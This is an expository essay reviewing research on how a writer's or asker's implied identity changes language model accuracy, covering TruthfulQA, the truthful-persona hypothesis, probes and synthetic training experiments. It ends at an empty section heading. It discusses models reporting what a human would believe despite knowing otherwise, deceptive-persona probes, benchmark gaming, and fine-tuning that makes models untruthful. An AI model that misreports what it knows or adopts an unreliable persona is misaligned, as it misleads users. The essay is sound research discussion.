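# How the implied identity and expertise of writer and reader affect the accuracy of language model answers

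## What an implied author is and how it could change an answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a document is likely to continue. It learns from an enormous collection of documents by doctors, students, novelists, salesmen, cranks and others who disagree with one another, and little in the collection indicates who is right. The model's answer to a factual question may therefore depend on who appears to be writing and who appears to be asking, as well as on the question itself. Either can make the answer more or less accurate. Researchers disagree about how this works and how much of the effect remains in the assistants that people now use.

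A medical reference work will probably name no established illness caused by the artificial sweetener aspartame, while a thread on a conspiracy forum will probably list several. A program that only predicts the next words of a text should match its answer to the source, because the reference work's answer would be a poor prediction of what the forum's members write. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, did roughly this when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked it which conditions aspartame causes, in *TruthfulQA*. After a prompt that asked for careful answers, it wrote that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. After a few sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, it listed cancer, diabetes, lupus, autism and brain tumours, among others. Lin and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the variation, so it shows that answers can change this much but doesn't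 show how often they do.

### The terms

Literary critics use "implied author" for the writer a reader infers from a text, who may differ from the real one. For a language model, the implied author is the kind of writer that a text's style, content or labels suggest. Evidence about that writer includes a web address at the top of the page, the vocabulary, the spelling, and a confident false claim earlier in the text.

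*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, developers train the model only to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model has no fixed speaker and continues a sermon as readily as a chemistry textbook. In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, reinforcing replies that are helpful and accurate.

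Experimenters who study identity usually add either a role prompt or a user description to a question. A role prompt assigns the model an identity, such as "You are a physics expert". A user description describes the person asking, for example in a short biography placed before the question. Experimenters compare the answers with a control condition, which is the same question without the addition. Some also fit a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to find out whether they contain information about some property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

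### A mixture of writers

The basic idea fits in one line. Sort the possible writers into kinds, and call each kind w. Then:

P(answer | context) = Σ_w P(w | context) × P(answer | w)

The probability of an answer is the sum, over all kinds of writer, of the probability that this kind produced the context times the probability that such a writer gives the answer.

Suppose there are only two kinds of writer. Careful writers answer the aspartame question correctly nine times in ten, and rumour-spreaders one time in ten. On a page that looks like a medical reference, the model assigns a 95% probability to a careful writer, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. On the forum it assigns a 20% probability to a careful writer, so the correct answer gets 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.26. The model's knowledge of aspartame is the same in both cases, and the result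 differs only because the model assigns different probabilities to the two kinds of writer.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. The weight on each kind of writer is proportional to how common that kind is, multiplied by how likely it is to produce the context. If the two kinds are equally common and a careful writer is nineteen times as likely as the other kind to produce the page, the weight on the careful writer is the 95% above.

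The gap between the two pages, 0.60, is the shift in weight (0.75) times the difference between the two writers (0.80). If both kinds of writer would name the same capital of France, that difference is close to zero and the framing should have almost no effect. Experiments on ordinary exam questions and on popular myths can therefore reach different conclusions about whether identity matters without either being wrong. Even complete certainty that the writer is careful raises the probability of the correct answer only to 0.9, because a framing can shift weight among the writers in the training text but cannot supply a fact that none of them had. The asker's identity affects the answer less directly, since a child's question on a homework site attracts different answerers or leads the same answerer to simplify.

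All this describes an ideal predictor of text. A real network need not compute the sum, and post-training pulls a model away from matching the frequencies of its training documents. But a network can learn to do something very similar. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor: one believed a set of statements A, another believed a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each. The articles it then generated matched the three kinds in proportions of 31%, 33% and 36%, close to the even split in the training data. A linear probe on the activations halfway through an article identified the kind of contributor with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state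 for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89% of the time. These contributors differ only in which statements they list, whereas real writers differ in many other ways.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter base model on real web text, with each document's web domain written above it for the first 90% of training. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The model got 54.7% right with no domain above the question, 60.9% with the domain of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board. Part of the gain with Fact Monster may reflect the site's genre rather than its reliability, since trivia sites, unlike message boards, are full of short questions followed by answers.

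Gao and colleagues also wrote a suitable address for each of ten tests. Adding these addresses raised the average score of a standard model, which had never seen addresses in training, from 55.7 to 55.8, while the model trained with addresses gained half a point. These are single training runs of small models, but the results match the formula's prediction that a label changes the weights only if training tied that label to a kind of text. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) separately proposes that models go further and group reliable writers from many subjects into one recognisable cluster.

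### TruthfulQA and its prompt test

Much of the early evidence about framing and accuracy comes from TruthfulQA, the benchmark behind the aspartame example. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote them to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. They first wrote questions that some people get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model.

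Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family. This suggests that the test measures imitation more than knowledge, since a model that is better at predicting human text is also better at reproducing human mistakes. A control supports this reading. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question so that it no longer involved a myth, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when the question was about mops, it answered that they can be used to clean floors.

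An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raised. The person who took the test as a human baseline gave answers that were truthful 94% of the time and both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

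They ran the largest GPT-3, a base model, under six framings, with these results in per cent:

| Framing | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (six trivia questions with answers) | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| No prompt | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Chat between two users | 47.5 | 75.0 | 23.3 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| "Helpful" | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| "Harmful" | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

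Over nine tenths of the rise in truthful answers, from 20% to 58%, came from answers that avoided falsehood by not telling the reader much. Truthful answers rose by 37.7 points between the default and the helpful prompt, but answers that were both truthful and informative (last column) rose by only 3.2. The model did slightly better on this combined measure with no prompt at all than with the helpful one. These results weaken Andreas's reading of the rise as evidence that models can tell true answers from false ones and prefer the true ones when the context points to an author who means to inform.

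The helpful prompt presents the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who was told to research each answer "without falling prey to any common myths" and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It then repeats the six trivia questions from the default prompt. Because the prompt combines an expert identity, a warning about myths and an instruction to abstain when in doubt, the results do not isolate the effect of any one of them. The chat framing, which mentions neither expertise nor truth, also more than doubled the truthful score.

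Lin and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt had a significant effect on truthfulness but not on the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. That is fair for the helpful prompt, but the harmful prompt lowered the combined share from 18.2% to 10.9%, too large a drop on 817 questions to attribute to chance. The harmful prompt shows three answers that a believer in conspiracies and energy healing might give, without telling the model to be wrong. The drop is the experiment's better evidence for an implied author, and it suggests that such an author can make answers worse. However, the model might have continued a run of dubious statements in the same way without inferring anything about their writer.

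These 2021 results come from a model that is long out of date, and the benchmark is dated too. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably close to human performance on it. They also found that the most capable models now often score highest, and that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability, which they attribute to post-training.

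The repair was incomplete. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for the 790 pairs in the current file, using six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Negation contributed the most, because the right response to a myth is often some form of "no". They have released a pruned set of 476 pairs on which the same classifier is 52.2% accurate.

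In an identity experiment, a role prompt that made a model sound more sceptical could therefore raise its score on the full set without making it any better informed. Probes can also rely on surface cues. Namjoo and colleagues used the full benchmark to fit a probe to the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The probe picked the true answer in only 26.7% of new pairs whose surface cues pointed the wrong way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A probe fitted on the pruned set reached 45.0%.

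### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer, or none, because it lacks the fact, because it is writing as someone who would get the question wrong, or because it has the fact but does not give it. Only the first is a lack of knowledge, which calls for more or better training data. The other two can in principle depend entirely on who seems to be writing or asking.

The second reason resembles a worry in AI safety research that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes. The paper contrasts a system that reports what its internal picture of a situation implies with one that reports what a human would believe on seeing the same evidence. The two give identical answers wherever the human is right, so developers who train a system on human-labelled answers may not be able to tell which kind they have built.

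Researchers try to rule out ignorance by first checking that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), for example, keeps only the questions that a model repeatedly answers correctly, varies the prompt slightly, and collects the cases where the model now fails. But ambiguous wording or a distracting phrase can cause such failures without any persona. Models also fail to recall facts that they store. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts tested, but fail to recall 26–34% of them directly and 11–12% even when allowed to reason first. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a related gap on questions where a model must choose between two scientists. In about 61% of one Claude configuration's errors, the model had answered both of the underlying factual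 questions correctly when asked them separately. So before attributing errors to an implied author, researchers have to show that the errors appear when the identity does, and preferably that they are the errors such a person would make.

Withholding is easier to detect because a refusal is usually visible in the text, but studies score it in opposite ways. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, while many accuracy tests count any response without an answer as not correct. A model that often refuses would score higher on the first kind of test and lower on the second, so a change in its score is hard to interpret unless refusals are counted separately.

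## The view that models infer whether the writer is reliable

A program can predict text better if it can infer who is writing. Andreas argued from this that language models sometimes form a rough internal representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far, and that this representation influences what they write next. In one example, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, continued a story about a character called Pat watching a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects the two to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, and then explained why Pat was wrong.

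Andreas points out that a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 does something similar with real text. It learned from 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings, yet the activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. The network wrote praise when the researchers held that unit at its maximum and complaints when they held it at its minimum. But liking a product is a much simpler trait than tending to be right, and Andreas warns that experiments like this one capture only a narrow part of a writer's beliefs and intentions.

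Simple classifiers can often tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, although nobody labelled the training text as true or false. This is a further problem for this account. Andreas argues that a model trained on people who disagree has no belief of its own about a disputed statement, because only the writers it imitates have beliefs. The model also cannot have learned to distinguish true from false by imitating one perfectly reliable source, since no writer is right about everything.

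### The truthful persona hypothesis

Joshi and colleagues propose a solution that adds a level above the individual writer. They suppose that a persona λ gives rise to an agent θ, and that the agent produces a text x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ), then x ~ p(x | θ)

An agent is a single source, such as the BBC or the US Centers for Disease Control, and θ stands for what it believes and how it writes. A persona is a group of agents who resemble one another. Joshi and colleagues propose that agents who tend to be right form such a group, because they agree on many facts and may also share a style, such as formal prose. The mixture formula from the previous section then has two sums in place of one:

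P(answer | context) = Σ_λ P(λ | context) × Σ_θ P(θ | λ, context) × P(answer | θ)

The extra level lets a model use a source's accuracy on one subject to predict its accuracy on another. Suppose that half of all sources belong to a truthful group, whose members give the true answer 90% of the time on every subject, and half to an untruthful group, whose members do so 10% of the time. A model then reads a new source that correctly answers one question each in medicine, law and history. The odds that this source belongs to the truthful group are 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1. The model should therefore assign a probability of almost 90% to the source being right about economics, even if it has read nothing by that source on economics. If accuracy on one subject were unrelated to accuracy on another, the same three answers would leave that probability at 50%.

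Joshi and colleagues claim that models infer the persona from the context, represent it in their activations and write accordingly. They also claim that models can do this only if the truthful agents in the training text have features in common.

Joshi and colleagues define a truthful text narrowly, as one that agrees with what most experts in the field accept. Their hypothesis covers only falsehoods that a model's training text supports, not errors that the model makes up. They also accept that, on their view, a model could not extend its truthfulness to a topic on which the training text contains no true statements.

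### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

If a model infers a persona while it reads, its activations should predict, before it writes anything, whether its answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a 2023 instruction-following model from Stanford. They asked it the TruthfulQA questions and recorded its activations at each layer and each token (a word or part of a word) of the question. GPT-judge, a language model trained to score TruthfulQA answers, labelled Alpaca's answers as truthful or untruthful. Joshi and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the activations for half of the questions and used them to predict the labels for the other half.

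The probes beat chance from the early layers on and did best at layer 17, with an F1 score of about 65%. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, and random guessing would score about 50%. A probe on the instruction, which was the same for every question, did no better than guessing. Performance rose as the model processed more of the question, through to the end. A probe that could also use the finished answer did only slightly better.

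Alpaca might be more accurate on some topics than others, in which case a probe could succeed by detecting the topic. Joshi and colleagues therefore checked the six largest question categories separately, and the probe did better than guessing in all but one. It did much better on economics than on stereotypes, which they take as a hint that there may be several smaller clusters of truthful writers instead of one.

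The signal is modest. Joshi and colleagues report a best accuracy of about 70% for the probes. In their fine-tuning experiment, 61% of the unmodified Alpaca's answers to a sample of the same questions were untruthful, so always predicting an untruthful answer would be correct about 61% of the time.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, as a question about why people behave strangely during a full moon would. A model may represent that assumption, or the gossipy wording, without representing any kind of writer. Joshi and colleagues largely concede this, writing that the persona is probably style or false presuppositions in the question, since the activations contain no information about the answer. This still counts as a persona under their broad definition, because a question's wording is evidence about the kind of page it appears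 on. However, a probe that detects trick questions would produce the same result in a model that infers nothing about writers.

The closest replication on newer models favours a simpler explanation. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, it computed a direction as the difference between the average activations on trivia questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average on those it got wrong. It scored the direction by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right ranks above one it gets wrong, with 0.5 for guessing. For Llama 3.3 70B, the direction scored 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.77 on questions about Olympic medals, but 0.50 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

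Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this direction as the model's confidence. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Darwin and Einstein. Questions that models answered by saying they did not know scored lowest. Whether a model can correctly give Einstein's birth year has little to do with who seems to be writing. Confidence cannot fully explain the results on TruthfulQA, where a model may be confident in a popular myth. Still, probes of this kind succeed where no truthful persona is involved. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted, before a model had written any code, whether its solutions to 444 programming tasks would pass their tests. The probe scored 0.88 on the same scale.

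Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the text of each question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model, without using the activations of the model under test. On new trivia questions, the best of these classifiers predicted the successes of Llama 3.1 8B better than the internal direction did (0.85 to 0.80). The internal direction did better only on different kinds of questions, such as those about cities (0.73 to 0.66). Joshi and colleagues fitted and tested their probe on the same benchmark, where a classifier given only the question text might do as well. The persona hypothesis predicts their result, but so do many other explanations, so the result adds little support for it.

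### Training on some questions and testing on others

The second experiment with Alpaca is stronger because it changes the model instead of only reading from it. Joshi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's questions are largely unrelated. A model that learns that blood type does not determine personality has learned nothing about whether one day's weather reflects the climate. If training on true answers to some questions makes the model's answers to others more truthful, the training must have changed something general.

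They fine-tuned one copy of Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and another on false answers to the same questions. As controls, they trained further copies on equally many questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries. These should improve question answering in general without touching the model's attitude to myths. They tested all the copies on the remaining 164 TruthfulQA questions and on 83 questions about misconceptions from BIG-bench, a separate collection of tests. The percentages of truthful answers were:

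| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The 95% margins of error are between 4 and 8 points for TruthfulQA and about 10 points for BIG-bench. The researchers, who served as the human judges, were stricter than GPT-judge, but on TruthfulQA both sets of ratings showed a large rise in truthfulness after training on true answers and a large fall after training on false ones.

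The effect also extended to subjects the model had not trained on. Joshi and colleagues withheld whole groups of categories from training in turn, such as the specialised fields from economics to nutrition, and tested the model on those. It improved almost as much as when it had trained on every category. Training on 20% of the questions, about 160, worked as well as training on 80%, and even placing 20 sample answers in the prompt, without any training, raised truthfulness substantially. Joshi and colleagues argue that so little data could not teach a model to be truthful from scratch, so the training must be steering it towards a persona that it already represents.

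The most obvious alternative explanation is that the model learned how to score well on TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many of the questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could learn from 160 examples to deny whatever a question presupposes. That habit would carry over from superstitions to nutrition, so leaving categories out of training does not test for it. The trivia control does not rule it out either. Trivia questions call for a short, definite answer, and Alpaca became less truthful after training on them. Lin and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-3, which gave fewer truthful answers after six sample trivia answers than with no prompt. In both cases, the form of the sample answers seems to have affected the score without changing the model's knowledge.

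Joshi and colleagues added the BIG-bench questions to check whether the model had learned tricks specific to TruthfulQA, and removed any that resembled TruthfulQA questions. Training on true answers raised the BIG-bench score from 54.2% to 59.4%, or about four more questions out of 83, which is well within the margin of error. If the 26-point gain on TruthfulQA in the human ratings came from a truthful persona that governs answers on every subject, the BIG-bench gain should have been much larger.

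Training on false answers did carry over to BIG-bench, cutting the score to 30.7%, a loss of about 20 questions and too many to be explained by chance. One explanation for the asymmetry is that the unmodified Alpaca was already answering BIG-bench about as truthfully as it could. It was a weak model that may not have known many of the answers it got wrong, and a shift in persona cannot supply a missing fact. Another explanation is that training on true answers taught Alpaca to deny claims, which helps on TruthfulQA but is of little use elsewhere. Researchers could test these explanations by asking Alpaca about the missed facts in neutral terms and by adding questions whose true answer is a surprising "yes". So far, there is good evidence that a model can learn a general disposition to give false answers, but much weaker evidence that it can learn one to give true answers.

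### The arithmetic experiment

Experiments on Alpaca cannot show that the structure of the training text produced the persona, because nobody can remove the reliable writers from the web text and retrain the model. Joshi and colleagues therefore created a small artificial setting in which they controlled every writer, and trained small networks from scratch on the resulting texts.

Each text in this world is one equation, preceded by the name of the agent who wrote it. The equations use made-up operators, and every operator has two readings, one of which the researchers labelled true. If the true reading of an operator is addition and the false one is subtraction, a truthful agent usually writes that 3 op 2 = 5, and an untruthful one that 3 op 2 = 1. A truthful agent uses the true reading with a probability between 80% and 100%, and an untruthful agent with a probability below 20%.

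The first test repeats the probing of Alpaca, this time with networks trained on two versions of a dataset, with 8 to 20 operators. In one version, agents A and B are truthful on every operator and agents C and D are untruthful on every operator, so A and B form a truthful cluster. In the other, each agent is truthful on a different set of operators. Every operator still has some agent who uses it correctly, but no group of agents is reliable overall. Joshi and colleagues fitted probes on half of the operators to predict from an unfinished equation whether the network would complete it truthfully, then tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the data contained a truthful cluster, whatever the number of operators. Without one, the results varied widely from run to run.

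The next test measures whether the network extends an agent's habits to an operator that the agent never uses in the training data. This test has seven agents and four operators. In the training data, agents A, B and C use all four operators, but D, E, F and G use only three. In the version with a truthful cluster, A and B are truthful on all four operators and C on none. G is truthful on all three of its operators, D on none, and E and F on only some.

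With the truthful cluster in the data, the network completed G's equations for the fourth operator with the true reading and D's with the false one, consistently over ten runs. It was less consistent for E and F. When A, B and C were instead each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, this pattern disappeared. The network then gave G, the most truthful of the new agents, the false reading of the fourth operator. The training agent most like G agreed with it on two operators but was untruthful on the fourth, and the network gave G that agent's reading. Both versions of the data contained the true reading of every operator, but only the version with the cluster connected those readings to one another.

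This is the best evidence that a model needs shared features among truthful writers, because the researchers changed those features and the model's behaviour changed too. But "truthful" is an arbitrary label here, since Joshi and colleagues chose at random which reading of an operator to call true. For the fourth operator, the true reading is the first two digits of x + x, and the false one is the last digit of x + y plus the first two digits of y. Nothing about the first rule makes it truer than the second. If someone swapped all the labels, the network would behave the same, and the researchers would report that it had learned an untruthful persona. The experiment shows that a network groups agents who agree and predicts that a new member of the group will agree on the next question too, which would hold equally for a group that shared an error.

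Joshi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In their experiments, each agent's name appears before its equations, whereas a real model has to infer who the writer is from the text. The true and false readings of an operator are about equally hard to compute, but in real text the truth might be easier or harder to model than falsehoods. Their truthful agents also agree on most or all operators, while reliable people disagree about some things.

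### Does the model work out both answers?

A network could use a persona in two ways. It could first decide what kind of agent is writing and then compute only that agent's answer, or it could compute both possible answers and then choose. Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of the second procedure in the network trained with a truthful cluster. They fitted one probe to read the true answer from the last layer's activations just before the network answered, and another to read the false answer. Since the two answers may share their opening digits, each probe had to name the first digit at which they differ. Control probes had to find the answer for a different, randomly chosen operator, to check that the network was not storing everything and that the probes were not doing the arithmetic themselves. The accuracies on the fourth operator, in per cent, were:

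| What the probe reads | Agent D (untruthful) | E | F | Agent G (truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7 | 91.9 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Control for true answer | 47.8 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| False answer | 96.4 | 94.7 | 90.8 | 79.3 |
| Control for false answer | 24.6 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 23.9 |

For every agent, both answers showed up in the activations far more clearly than the control answers did. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the network computes both answers and then selects one according to the persona. If large models do the same, it would help explain why so little fine-tuning can make them more truthful, since the training would only have to change which answer the model selects.

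The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the design of the task made it likely in advance. Even the most truthful agents sometimes use the false reading, so a network that predicts them well has to give both answers some probability. It calculates those probabilities directly from the last layer, the same layer the probes read. The probes also recover the false answer least accurately for G, the agent least likely to give it, as one would expect if they were partly reading the network's prediction of the agent's answer.

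The second half, that the network picks between answers it has already computed, needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers could check whether both answers are present in earlier layers, before the persona has had any effect, or change the activations that encode the persona and see whether the network switches answers. Joshi and colleagues left the question of whether larger models do this to future work. When a model writes as someone who would get a question wrong, its developers may be able to recover the true answer, but only if the model has computed it.

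### Recognising reliable sources without a name

The arithmetic setup differs most from the web in putting a name in front of each equation. Joshi and colleagues reply that other researchers have found models representing properties of agents that the text does not mention. Later work provides stronger evidence for their view.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies in different styles, such as a newspaper's and a novel's. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on both versions and then checked which version's facts it gave a higher probability. With no preference, each style would win half of the comparisons. The newspaper's facts won 63.9% of the time against the novel's and 60.7% against those of social media posts, and correctly spelled biographies won 59.5% of the time against badly spelled ones.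 The newspaper still won 64.8% of the time when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test. In Pythia, another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

Li and colleagues then showed where such a preference could come from. They attributed conflicting biographies to two sets of invented newspapers and added unattributed biographies that mostly agreed with one set. The model came to prefer facts from that set, including facts about people on whom it had no other evidence. Its activations for newspapers in the same set also moved closer together, which is some of the most direct evidence so far that models group sources. The preference for newspapers over novels also depended on the other training text. It vanished when that text supported both styles equally, and reversed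 when the text supported the novels nine times out of ten.

Two earlier experiments gave similar results with labelled sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) taught a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that statements beginning with one random string of letters matched the rest of its training data, while statements beginning with another did not. In later training on new statements, the model learned more from those with the reliable string. The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers remain puzzled that, on one test, the model did better with statements that carried a new string than with those that carried the reliable one. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots,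 and models learned to repeat the descriptions from the outlet that other training examples confirmed more often.

These three studies are mostly about which of two conflicting claims a model learns during training. The persona hypothesis is also about how a model answers after training, when its knowledge is fixed and only the apparent writer changes. Gao and colleagues tested this more directly by putting web addresses above their questions, which changed the model's accuracy. But that model, like the arithmetic networks, was trained mostly on data labelled by source.

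More recent work has looked for personas inside post-trained models. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) asked Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, and averaged the model's activations for each character. The direction along which these averages varied most separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones. The model's ordinary assistant voice was close to the honest group. The same direction helped detect deception in five other datasets, and the pattern also appeared in Llama 3 8B.

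An honest character can still be misinformed, and a sincere believer in a myth would presumably count as honest. The characters also existed only because the researchers asked for them, so the study does not show that the model sorts ordinary text this way. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct states of the model or a product of how they built the direction. The two Llamas, like the other models tested here, are far weaker than the assistants of 2026.

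### Truth or agreement

The arithmetic experiment and the invented newspapers both suggest that models may be learning to recognise sources that agree with one another, whether or not those sources are right. Such a model would still tend to be truthful if something about true statements themselves led it to favour them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested for this by training networks on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing in the text indicated who had written each solution.

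When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. An even split would be 50%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 49%. The contrast held in networks of up to 3 billion parameters. When the false rule appeared in 60% of the texts, a network gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of cases. The correct solution was still slightly more probable when the false rule corrupted only the first step of a calculation, an exception Krestnikov cannot fully explain.

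This bears on whether true answers are easier to model, a question Joshi and colleagues left open. In these networks, truth had an advantage mainly over errors that were hard to predict. Popular myths are predictable errors, since thousands of people repeat them in nearly the same form, and TruthfulQA consists largely of such myths. Clues about the writer would therefore be most useful to a model in these cases. The clues that Li and colleagues identified, such as formal style and good spelling, work because sources that have them usually agree with the rest of the training text. Where formal, well-spelled sources share a mistake, the same clues should make a model more likely to repeat it.

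## The view that models track whether the surrounding statements are true

A model may be able to use the truth of surrounding statements to predict whether a claim is true, without stylistic clues such as formal prose or good spelling. If a page begins by asserting that the moon landing was a hoax, its other claims are more likely to be false too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis": true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The paper uses it to explain truth directions, which are directions in a model's activation space along which true and false statements separate. A model that has memorised many facts could detect that a statement contradicts them and predict that the rest of the text is less likely to be true. It could therefore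 develop an internal signal for truth even if nobody labelled its training text and the true and false passages were written in the same style.

### A text with one hidden bit

Ravfogel and colleagues test the idea on artificial texts made up of a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x' and a second attribute y', as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each text, a hidden bit T equals 1 with probability ρ (the share of true texts). Both attributes are correct if T is 1, and both are drawn at random from the set of all attributes, A, if T is 0. The texts contain only these four parts, so the attributes are the only clue to T.

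Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. The value of knowing T is the average penalty it saves on the last item, y'. A model that ignores T can do no better than these probabilities, where |A| is the number of attributes:

P(y' is correct) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

P(y' is a particular wrong attribute) = (1 − ρ)/|A|

When |A| is large, the first probability is close to ρ, and the average penalty is approximately

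L(without T) ≈ −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log |A|

A model that knows T pays nothing when T is 1, because it is certain of the answer. When T is 0 it has to guess among all the attributes, which costs log |A|. Its average penalty is therefore

L(with T) = (1 − ρ) log |A|

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the value of the bit:

L(without T) − L(with T) ≈ −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) = H₂(ρ)

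This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. It is highest, at 1 bit, when half of the texts are true. When 99% are true, as in most of the experiments, it is about 0.08 bits. But with 512 attributes, the model that ignores T has an average penalty of only 0.17 bits on this item, so knowing T removes almost half of that penalty.

A model that has memorised the correct attributes has enough information to infer the bit T almost perfectly from the first statement. A wrong attribute proves that T is 0. A correct one could be a random draw that happened to match, but with 512 attributes and 99% of texts true, the odds against that are about 50,000 to 1.

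### Comparing the stored fact with the one on the page

Ravfogel and colleagues studied how a network computes the bit by training one with a single attention layer, simple enough for them to read its weights. In the trained network, each subject adds its correct attribute to a running total, which is a vector, and subtracts itself. Each attribute adds the subject it belongs to and subtracts itself. After "France, Paris", France has added Paris and subtracted France, while Paris has added France and subtracted Paris, so these terms cancel. After "France, Rome", France has again added Paris and subtracted France, but Rome has added Italy and subtracted Rome, so nothing cancels. The vector is therefore longer after a false statement than after a true one.

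A linear probe cannot detect this difference directly. Before any further processing, the vector for a statement is the sum of a vector for the subject and a vector for the attribute. The vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", so no flat boundary can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

Normalisation, a standard step that rescales every vector to the same length, makes the difference detectable. Some components, such as the one that marks a word's position, are the same in every text, and rescaling shrinks them more when the original vector is longer. In the simplest case, where all four weights equal 1, rescaling reduces the position component from 1 to 0.71 after a true statement and to 0.58 after a false one. A threshold between those two values separates true statements from false ones.

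The rescaling also adjusts the network's confidence. It strengthens the preference for the correct second attribute after a true statement, but after a false one the prediction is much flatter, and the correct attributes of the first and second subjects tie as the most likely answers.

### Facts first, truth later

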